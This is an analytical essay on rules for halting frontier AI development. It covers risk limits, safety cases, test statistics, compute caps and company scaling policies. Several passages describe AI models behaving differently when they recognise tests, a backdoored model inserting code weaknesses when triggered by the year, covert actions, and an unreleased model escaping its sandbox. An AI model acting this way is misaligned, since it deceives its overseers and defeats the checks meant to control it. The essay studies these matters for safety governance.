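The model's added risk is 200 times the absolute limit that Buhl and colleagues sketched, which is one in ten million a year. The model passes the marginal standard if "significant" means an increase of more than 5 percent. Whether the company has taken all reasonable measures depends on what else it could do. Suppose it could halve the added risk by checking the identity of customers who ask about biology, at a cost of $5 million a year. If an attack would kill 10,000 people on average, and each death counts as $10 million, the checks would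 prevent about $1 million of harm a year. They would cost five times their benefit, but with a disproportion factor of 10 the company would still have to introduce them. It would then pass that test, although the remaining risk would be 100 times the absolute limit.

Whether a company meets the strong-argument standard depends on who judges the argument. The company's leaders might find its filter tests convincing, while an outside reviewer might notice that the testers had only two weeks and did not try the newest jailbreaks.

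| Standard | Without identity checks | With identity checks |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit of one in ten million a year | Fails | Fails |
| Increase of at most 5 percent in existing risk | Passes | Passes |
| All reasonable measures | Fails | Passes |
| Strong argument | Depends on the reviewer | Depends on the reviewer |

A different model could reverse the first two results. If the existing risk were one in a billion a year, a model that raised it by half would be far below the absolute limit but fail the marginal standard.

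The marginal standard has a sound basis, since halting a model prevents no harm if the model adds none. But it lets small additions accumulate. If ten developers in turn each raise the risk by 2 percent, together they raise it by 22 percent, yet each one passes and can count the others' models as part of the existing danger. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, prevents this accumulation. So does a limit in percentage points, which Koessler and colleagues use in an example about cybercrime, because the permitted addition does not grow as the background risk rises.

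An absolute limit avoids these problems but depends on risk estimates that Koessler and colleagues call highly unreliable. They also warn that it gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. They would therefore use risk limits mainly to set capability thresholds. Analysts would trace how a capability could lead to harm, estimate the capability level at which the risk exceeds the limit, and work out which safeguards would bring the risk back under the limit. Companies would then mostly test for the capability, which is easier to measure than the risk.

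Unreliable estimates can sometimes still support a verdict. If the experts in the example have overestimated the added risk tenfold, the true figure is one in 500,000 a year, still 20 times the absolute limit. If they have underestimated it tenfold, the model increases the existing risk by 20 percent and also fails the marginal standard.

If a capability really is unacceptable without a safeguard, only an absolute limit consistently leads to a halt. The reasonable-measures standard lets a developer continue when no affordable safeguard exists, and the marginal standard lets it continue when its rivals are equally careless. The strong-argument standard is incomplete because it doesn't specify what the developer must show. Without a limit, a reviewer can only judge whether the company seems to have been careful.

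### How a developer builds a safety case

To convince a reviewer, a developer can write a safety case, in which it divides its main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. According to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case differs from a checklist or a folder of test results because the developer has to explain why the evidence is enough. A developer that shows it followed its own policy would also have to show why following the policy keeps the risk acceptable.

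In the bioweapon example, the main claim might be that no novice will get enough help from the model to make a weapon while the company offers it only through its own servers. The company could support this with four smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks most dangerous requests | Trials with paid expert attackers | A new jailbreak |
| Monitoring catches persistent attackers before they learn enough | Staged attacks hidden in ordinary traffic | Attackers who use many accounts |
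| The company fixes new jailbreaks quickly | Drills and records of past repairs | A jailbreak that users share privately |
| Nobody steals the weights | Break-in attempts by hired specialists | An employee who works for a foreign state |

Suppose an attacker needs 50 dangerous answers and 5 percent of attempts get past the filter, so the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts. If monitoring has a 1 percent chance of catching each attempt, and the company then bans the attacker for good, the chance of finishing is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000. If somebody finds a jailbreak that works every time, the attacker needs only 50 attempts, and the chance of finishing rises to 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60 percent. The safety case therefore depends on how quickly the company finds and repairs such a jailbreak. This weakness is much easier to see in a written argument than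 in a list of test scores.

The company must also state the scope of the case. This one would not apply if the company published the weights, and further training might invalidate it. In a sample case by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and software, and for extra training with up to 10 percent of the original computing power. It must write a new case if the gains or the training exceed those margins. After release, it keeps checking its claims against experience, for example by comparing the filter's actual success rate with the predicted one.

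Developers can argue that a model could not cause serious harm even if it tried (an inability argument), or that safeguards would stop the harm (a control argument, like most of the one above). They can also argue that the model is trustworthy enough not to misuse its abilities, or rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have examined it. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues considered inability arguments feasible for the models of the day, but found no well-established methods for supporting the other kinds. The evidence can include experiments, mathematical models, formal proofs, expert judgement and records of how the company works. Reviewers should repeat some of the tests themselves.

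Besides good documents, a workable regime would need developers and regulators to agree on methods and on how strong a case must be, which depends partly on how harmful each of the two errors would be. Within a company, different people would have to write, review and attack each case. Reviewers would need time, expertise, access to the model and the power to demand information, and a regulator might have to pay unusually high salaries to hire them. The regulator would also need secure storage for company secrets and some check on its own decisions, such as an appeals process. Buhl and colleagues suggest that an outside group could write an opposing "risk case", so that the reviewer hears more than the developer's side.

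Safety cases depend heavily on good reviewers. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, which Buhl and colleagues cite, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger because the people responsible assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but there is little hard evidence that they prevent accidents.

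For the most dangerous systems, a regime would also need safeguards that did not exist in 2024. Buhl and colleagues think regulators can require safety cases before these safeguards exist. They say nobody should deploy a system if an adequate case for it can't be written.

### What a clean test record can prove

If a company tests its filter in 1,000 independent trials without a failure, it can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.3 percent, but it has not shown that the filter never fails. When the failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *e*⁻ⁿᵖ if *p* is small. This chance is 5 percent when *np* is about 3, so after *n* clean trials the company can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

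With 1,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about three in 1,000. To show a rate below one in a million, the company needs about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure. Even a rate of one in a million may be too high. At that rate, if 10,000 people make 100 attempts each, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63 percent.

A computer can run three million simple prompts, but serious attacks take skill. If an expert needs an hour for each attempt, three million attempts would take 1,500 working years. Testing cannot directly establish that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is at most one in ten million, because each trial would be a year of real use and the developer would need 30 million years without a catastrophe.

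Aircraft makers face the same problem, since nobody can make three billion hours of test flights. Like nuclear operators, they estimate the overall risk from the failure rates of individual parts. An AI developer could try this with layers of safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes such layers, including sandboxes for models during research, close monitoring of models that staff use, and protection against misuse after release. If a filter and a monitor each miss one attack in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both miss one in a million. About 3,000 trials of each without a miss would support that figure. But if the monitor misses a tenth of the attacks that get past the filter, both miss one in 10,000. That could easily happen if the company trained both on the same examples.

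The rule also holds only if the trials are independent. A million rewordings of the same 300 questions may reveal little more than the original 300, in which case the company has shown only that the failure rate is below 1 percent.

More importantly, the trials have to resemble real use. Attackers search for a weakness, repeat whatever works and share it, so their requests are not a random sample. A filter that fails once in a million test prompts might fail almost every time once somebody publishes a prompt that gets past it. The measured failure rate applies only to the attacks that the testers tried, and it puts no limit on how well a method they didn't think of will work.

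### Models that recognise tests

The calculation also fails if a model behaves differently during testing. Suppose a model recognises a share *w* of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other tests provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, so the limit rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*n*(1 − *w*)). The developer usually doesn't know *w*. If it is 90 percent, three million clean trials show only that the model's failure rate is below one in 100,000. If it is 100 percent, the trials provide no evidence about how the model behaves in real use.

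*Sleeper Agents* (2024) is one of the studies Buhl and colleagues cite on this danger. Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The experiment showed that a model could pass tests under one condition and fail under another, but the researchers had deliberately trained it to do so.

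Later work found that ordinary models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. Models were better at recognizing tests that involved carrying out a task than tests that were only a conversation. This is a problem for a halt rule because testers often use such tasks to look for dangerous abilities.

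Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions. Its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, but the trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. The researchers showed that this awareness reduced covert actions, so part of the improvement might disappear in real use. Later that year, Anthropic researchers suppressed the Claude Sonnet 4.5 model's internal signals of being in a test, and the model misbehaved more in some scenarios.

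Developers can make tests more realistic, for instance by replaying real conversations, or look inside the model for signs that it knows it is being tested. Both reduce the problem, but developers still can't tell how many tests the model recognises. Evidence from actual use is less affected, but a company can get it only by taking the risk of deploying the model. The problem also weakens arguments that a model is unable to cause harm, because a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly.

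### Westover's objections

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, accepts that assessing risk is important but thinks that making progress depend on safety cases is the wrong way to slow AI now. The essay, published by the AI Futures Project on 30 November, is one of the most detailed criticisms of this form of halt rule. Under the rule, a company must argue convincingly that a model will not cause harm or escape human control before deploying it. If outside auditors reject the argument, the company must halt development until it has answered their concerns.

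He compares the system to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Waiting also makes it harder for companies or countries to stop together. People have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop later, whereas a company that stops now shows it is serious by giving something up. And if the danger arrives suddenly, there may be no time to negotiate an international agreement.

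The natural reply is to build in a wide enough buffer. If a model goes from the trigger to the danger point in two months, but the company needs three months to test it and stop its projects, the buffer is too narrow. The more AI speeds up its own development, the wider the buffer must be, and a wider buffer will halt more models that are harmless. The coordination part of the objection is harder to answer, because a company that has not yet reached a threshold has given its rivals no proof that it will hold back.

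Westover also objects that blocking dangerous deployments does nothing to stop theft. He imagines a magic box that always correctly shows whether deploying a model would directly cause harm. Even with such a box, a company could keep improving its methods without deploying anything, and a foreign state or a criminal group could steal those methods and build a dangerous model. He thinks the decision to continue should take security into account, though he does not claim that poor security means companies must stop at once, since better AI might help them secure their systems.

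A safety case can cover theft of the weights, as the example above does, and the 2024 proposal by Wasil and colleagues required this. Stolen methods are a bigger problem. Even if the company's current model is harmless and securely stored, stolen research notes may bring someone else closer to building a dangerous one. A rule that halts one model at a time would not address this unless it also set security requirements for the research.

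Westover's most serious objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of being dangerous is safe. Reviewers will therefore have to rely on confusing and disputed judgements while companies press them to approve the model. He expects that tests often won't produce strong evidence of danger even when the danger is great, and that companies will carry on as before, but with "a stamp of approval".

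Some evidence of that pressure comes from David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches. He left the company and published an essay about it in October 2026. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reported his view that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. He blamed the culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson's account carries some weight because his job was to document the launches, but it is only one former employee's view and cannot show how often the company approves something it should not.

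Unprincipled judgements also leave room for favouritism. Auditors or regulators could approve one company's model and reject another's for reasons unrelated to safety, and a legislator would struggle to write a rule that prevented this. Buhl and colleagues had already warned that the subjectivity of safety case review makes it easier to grant undue favours. They thought specific rules also risked capture, since companies can lobby the officials writing them.

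Finally, Westover says the system might halt AI for too long, which would delay its benefits and could let an adversary build powerful AI first. He also fears that reviewers will approve too much, and reviewers without a reliable method can make both mistakes. They might approve a dangerous model from a company with influence in Washington and reject a harmless one from a company without it.

He adds that companies would have less reason to release models to the public, or to give them tasks in which they might do something bad, such as tests of hacking ability. People outside the companies might then underestimate what AI can do. A separate duty to test models would deal with part of this problem, but the public would still have less experience with AI under any rule that keeps models from being released.

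### Capping research compute

Westover would slow AI research without waiting for a verdict on any particular model. He thinks the incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and recent security failures at AI companies already show that developing AI at full speed is unsafe. As a stopgap, he suggests waiting six months before using a new model for AI research, banning the use of models made after January 2026 for this research, or limiting the computing power used for it. The limit could be zero, or 10 percent of compute spending at the end of 2026. Meanwhile, companies would improve their security, governments would seek an international ban, and researchers would develop a proper science of risk assessment.

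In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, his colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026) describe how a limit on computing power might work. Each company would log every job on its chips, classify it by whether it improves AI capabilities, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In their example, a company starts with 64 percent of its computing power in capabilities research, 19 percent in serving customers and 4 percent in other research, including safety. A limit would move most of the capabilities research share to serving customers, safeguards and safety work.

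They roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the point at which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so it would have to be used to work towards a more lasting policy. Lifland likewise thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown.

The cap is easier to audit than a safety case because checking it doesn't require understanding what a model might do. But the auditor still has to decide what counts as capabilities research, which Larsen and Dean admit they cannot define precisely. A company might describe an experiment as safety work even though it also makes the model more capable. Larsen and Dean would count such experiments as capabilities research, which closes that loophole but also restricts some useful safety research.

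Limits of this kind also differ in whether they grow with a company's computing power. If a company's total computing power doubles in a year, a limit of 15 percent of its current total doubles too, so the company can do twice as much research as when the limit began. A limit of 10 percent of the 2026 total stays the same size, and would be only 5 percent of the doubled total.

A cap may also do less for safety than its supporters hope. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a company that divides its computing power between capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, shifting computing power early from customers to safety research reduces it to 51 percent. A 25 percent chance falls to 14 percent. The best rule that Gan tested, which also cut capabilities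 research, lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

This result depends on Gan's assumption that the regulator must limit both the services customers lose and how long any capability is delayed. Supporters of a long slowdown would reject that assumption, and because of it the model cannot show what a delay of many years would achieve. The result is better evidence that a short delay adds little if the company already spends generously on safety research. Under every rule Gan tested, the remaining chance of catastrophe was more than a million times the yearly limit in Buhl and colleagues' sample case.

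### The case for safety cases

Some developers now use safety cases during training as well as at release, which partly answers the complaint that they stop too late. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that structured safety documents should be required before developers continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears at each new level of capability.

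*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes several safeguards in the guidelines against easy approval. Another staff member writes a dissent that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to respond. The head of safety, the chief scientist and a senior research manager can each veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody answers an urgent alert in time. If someone discovers a flaw that might invalidate the safety case, this triggers a plan to pause every run that relies on it. The company also tracks whether models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour to them.

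Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, so the arrangement does not remove the commercial pressure that worries Westover. Outside reviewers may help. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire had begun examining its models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors have better information than most outsiders have had, but they have no power to stop a run.

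The laws Amodei proposed in November would combine risk assessment, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators with limits on how fast AI may improve itself and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development. A speed limit would provide some protection if reviewers misjudged a model, and reviewers could stop a dangerous model that the speed limit allowed. Audits of computing power would help enforce both the reviews and the speed limit, since a company could otherwise follow the rules on only some of its chips.

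A cap also provides no criterion for lifting it. Westover wants a ban to last until there is a science of building powerful AI safely, and someone will then have to judge whether that science is good enough. They will need much the same evidence as a safety case requires. Buhl and colleagues argue that writing early safety cases is probably essential for developing the method, but they warn decision-makers not to rely on these cases until the method is more robust.

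The disagreement is partly about what reviewers would do with a weak safety case. If Westover is right that nobody can yet make a compelling safety case for a dangerous model, then honest reviewers who placed the burden of proof on the developer would reject every such model, as the rule's supporters intend. He predicts that reviewers will approve them anyway. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found deception, which shows that a company can refuse to release a model after bad test results. A profitable model that has passed its tests is a harder case for reviewers when the only objection is that the tests were not good enough.

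## Companies' own promises to halt, and the halts they have made

So far, developers have mostly judged their own safety measures, under policies that they wrote and can rewrite. Anthropic published the first of these, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes it as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model exceeded a certain level of ability, for example in biology. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about models that capable.

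The policy also contained a promise to halt. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, quote the company's description of the policy as a promise "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. (Both are researchers at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance.)

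Other companies copied the policy, as Anthropic had hoped. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and 11 other companies had one by early 2026. Anthropic also hoped that by the time models reached the higher levels, governments would see the danger and help with safeguards that no company could build alone, but this did not happen.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to explain how it would keep the risks below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep the risks below the thresholds.

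This promise is a halt rule that covers building as well as release. It also answers the infeasibility claim, since a company that cannot find a mitigation has to stop. But each company sets its own thresholds and assesses its own models, and there is no penalty for breaking the promise. A company can also change a threshold to avoid halting without breaking the promise. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* showed that not every company wrote the promise into its own policy.

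Before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said that it remained committed to what it had promised in Seoul.

### What three leading developers promise now

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops if a safeguard is missing | Development and release, but only in two scenarios that depend on rivals | Release at the "High" threshold, and development too at "Critical" | Release, and large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research |
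| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of a staff group | An internal governance body |
| Main exception | The duty to delay can end when the company loses its lead | A rival releases a similar model without comparable safeguards | Other developers do not adopt similar measures |

The OpenAI column comes from the company's Preparedness Framework of April 2025. OpenAI says a board committee oversees the leadership's decisions under the framework. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk really has changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It must also judge that the overall risk of severe harm will not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published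 in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new legal requirements, keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

Under Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, the company would put development or deployment on hold, or add other protections such as more precise tests, if a model approached a dangerous capability before the mitigations were ready. The September 2025 version requires a governance body to find the safety case adequate before release. The company also warned that some of its measures do little good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that whether it adopts them itself may depend on what others do.

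All three companies therefore leave themselves room to continue if their rivals are careless. Anthropic leaves itself the most room, although it began with the strictest promise.

### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

According to Williams and Freund, even Anthropic's strict 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions, but only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. The second version, from October 2024, had a much wider exception. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

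Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. For each capability threshold, it now has one list of what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do and another of what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the items on the second list that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

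The lists differ most for the most dangerous models. If a model could significantly help moderately resourced teams with expert backing to make new biological or chemical weapons far deadlier than Covid-19, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to send policy recommendations to governments. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that such attacks will not become significantly more likely. This would probably require level 4 security on a scale devised by RAND, an American think tank. That level is meant to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model's weights, and under its old policy Anthropic had promised to reach it on its own.

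Anthropic defended the change by saying that the safeguards for higher levels "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action", and cited RAND's finding that level 5 security is not currently possible. Under a halt rule, a company that could not implement the safeguards would have to stop when its models reached those levels. Anthropic changed the rule before its models reached them. It had considered defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but decided that this would undermine the policy's intention. Admitting that it might be unable to implement the safeguards alone was more honest, but left Anthropic just as free to continue.

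The change also altered Anthropic's default. As Williams and Freund point out, the company used to start from a high level of protection and could lower it if others did less. Now it starts from a lower level and raises it if others do more, or if it has a clear lead. This shifts the burden of proof from Anthropic, which would have had to justify continuing without the safeguards, to its critics, who now have to justify a halt.

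Anthropic still has some duty to explain itself. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why the benefits justify it. If the industry's risk is high and Anthropic defends its decision partly by pointing to its rivals, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument is a major part of the defense, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, as well as from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

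Anthropic has revised the policy three times since. According to its log of changes (Anthropic 2026), version 3.1, from April, states more clearly that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as any company is. Version 3.2 gave the trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, from May, revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

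### The remaining promises to delay

The remaining part of the promise to halt is in Appendix A of version 3.0. It applies to "highly capable" models, those that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. For now, Anthropic judges whether a model meets this definition only by its effect on AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It no longer has to delay if it stops believing it has a significant lead. A company with a two-month lead would have to delay for about two months at most, even if it still hadn't found the missing safeguard.

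If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show the risk is contained, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good. Under a third promise, if a competitor has an improved safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay when at least one careless rival is close behind. Anthropic worries about this case most, and it is probably the most likely one. The company also admits that it often won't have enough information to know which scenario it is in. Both promises to delay require clear or strong evidence about competitors, so when the company is uncertain, it may usually go ahead.

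The promises apply only to models that count as "highly capable." In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either twice the progress or researchers who are twice as productive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specifies twice the progress. If a normal year brought the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power, the threshold year would have to bring an 81-fold increase. The threshold is also met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model could meet neither test, and so not trigger Appendix A, but still be extremely dangerous in other ways, such as being able to break into computers.

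### Karnofsky's defence and the charge of broken trust

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later wrote the Carnegie primer on if-then commitments. In defending the change, he said he had wanted the policies to push companies to build safeguards, to test ideas for later regulation and to create agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause had never been a main goal. He regretted that the original policy had given such a strong impression of a promise to pause unilaterally.

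Karnofsky thought Anthropic's policy had worked when its goals were ambitious but achievable. The ASL-3 standard led the company to build filters that resist jailbreaks, which required many busy departments to cooperate. But Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the higher levels within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

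He did not think such a pause would persuade anybody. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected it to make Anthropic look deluded while its rivals recruited its staff and raised more money. A company in the lead may also have a better chance of persuading others to slow down than one that has dropped out. He accepted that pausing while rivals continued might be right in some future circumstances, but did not trust himself to define them in advance.

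Critics replied that a promise is of little use if the company can withdraw it when keeping it becomes expensive. One of them recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding the company, like Odysseus tied to the mast. Others said people had chosen their careers partly because of the policy. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what. He also noted that his earlier writing had discussed escape clauses, and the Carnegie primer does suggest one.

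Williams and Freund take a middle position. They were dismayed at first, mainly because dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They argue that breaking the promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, whereas Anthropic will draw much less attention if it admits to a high risk in a Risk Report and justifies the release anyway. They also say that Anthropic failed to correct people who believed the promise was binding. But they had never thought the company likely to pause, and they prefer honesty about this to a promise it would not keep. They value the new reports, particularly because these cover models that only Anthropic's staff use.

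Their support comes with reservations. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and it could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum amount of spending on safety. Other companies may copy the weaker promise without the new reports. And if Anthropic thinks only collective action can solve the problem, it should press harder for regulation.

The charge that Anthropic broke trust is fair, given what the public believed it had promised. People who read the exception in the second version closely had less reason to feel deceived, but a company that benefits from a reputation for restraint has some duty to correct those who overestimate its restraint. Anthropic was probably the most safety-minded of the large developers, and it still withdrew the promise before it had to keep it, which shows how little a voluntary halt rule guarantees.

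### When one company's halt makes things worse

Anthropic mainly defended the change by arguing that the danger depends on all developers together. It wrote that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and that the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

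A hypothetical example shows when the argument holds. Suppose that company A's model carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, company B's carries 5 percent, and the two risks are independent. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 0.98 × 0.95, or 93.1 percent, so the total risk is 6.9 percent. If A halts and B's risk stays at 5 percent, the total falls by 1.9 percentage points. But if A's halt causes B's risk to rise above 6.9 percent, the total risk is higher than if A had not halted.

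B's risk might rise because A's customers switch to B, or because B can no longer copy A's safety research. That risk would have to rise by more than a third to cancel the benefit of A's halt, which seems a lot for one competitor's absence. But with more rivals, a smaller rise is enough. With four companies like B, the total risk is 20.2 percent with A and 18.5 percent without it. If A's halt raised the risk from each of the four from 5 to 5.5 percent, the benefit would disappear.

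A halt could also make B safer, for instance by alarming the government into regulating. Suppose there is a one in four chance that regulation cuts B's risk to 2 percent, and that otherwise B's risk rises to 7.5 percent. The average risk is 6.1 percent, so the halt helps. If the chance of regulation is only one in ten, the average risk is 6.95 percent, and the halt does slightly more harm than good. Karnofsky's doubts that a pause would persuade anyone are therefore central to his case.

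The comparison so far assumes that A stays out for good, but under a halt rule A returns when its safeguards work. If A comes back with a risk of 0.5 percent and B is still at 5, the total is 5.5 percent, below the original 6.9. The halt would have been a mistake only if B's risk stayed above 6.4 percent after A returned. A long halt is more likely than a short one to keep B's risk that high, so the collective-action argument is strongest when safeguards would take years to build.

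The argument also depends on A being the safer company. If A's risk is 5 percent and B's is 2, A's halt would increase the total risk only if B's risk more than tripled. But A judges for itself whether it is the safer company, and few developers believe that they are the reckless one. Every company can therefore give the same reason to continue. If both do, the total risk stays at 6.9 percent, even though both would prefer that neither model was dangerous.

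The argument can justify a company in refusing to promise that it will halt whatever its rivals do. It does not show that a halt would be harmful in any particular case, and it supports a rule that binds both A and B. Anthropic agrees with that last point. Its policy recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

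### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

A company that promises to halt at a threshold has a reason to find that it has not reached it. Anthropic had to decide whether its models had crossed the thresholds it had set, and finding that they had could require very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund list this incentive among the company's reasons for the new policy, because it could mislead the public about the danger.

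The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it usually has been. Anthropic reports that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still unclear. By the time such trials finish, developers have more powerful models.

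In May 2025 Anthropic was unsure whether its model had crossed the line, and it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, which it could do at a reasonable cost. Suppose that a safeguard costs $100 million and a year's pause costs $20 billion. A company that is half convinced that its model has crossed a line may well pay for the safeguard, but it will look much harder for reasons to avoid the pause. The incentive to conclude that a model is below a threshold is therefore strongest where crossing it would require a pause, and those are the thresholds where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

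A later decision shows how much room for judgement the company had. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required a formal case that the company had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement. Nothing suggests that Anthropic acted in bad faith, and it published a report on the model's capacity for sabotage even though its verdict did not require one. But the decision was very close, and outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's own judgement.

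Removing the consequences, as Anthropic did, makes it easier for a company to be frank, but it also removes the reason to measure the capability, which was to decide whether to stop. A rule could instead let someone outside the company declare that a model has crossed the threshold. Under version 3.0, Anthropic still has something to lose by classing a model as "highly capable", because that can lead to a delay under Appendix A, and to a compulsory outside review if the company has redacted much of its report.

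### The halts of 2026

Developers stopped work several times in 2026, not always by choice. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that the US government had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Officials acted because of the models' capabilities and under few published rules, so it is hard to say what evidence of safety would have satisfied them.

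OpenAI made its first voluntary halt in August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it was supposed to work in. The pause covered some reinforcement learning and was planned to last two weeks.

A few weeks later, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that agreement might be hard to reach. At the time, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Training less would free chips for customers, so outsiders may struggle to tell how much of a pause is due to caution.

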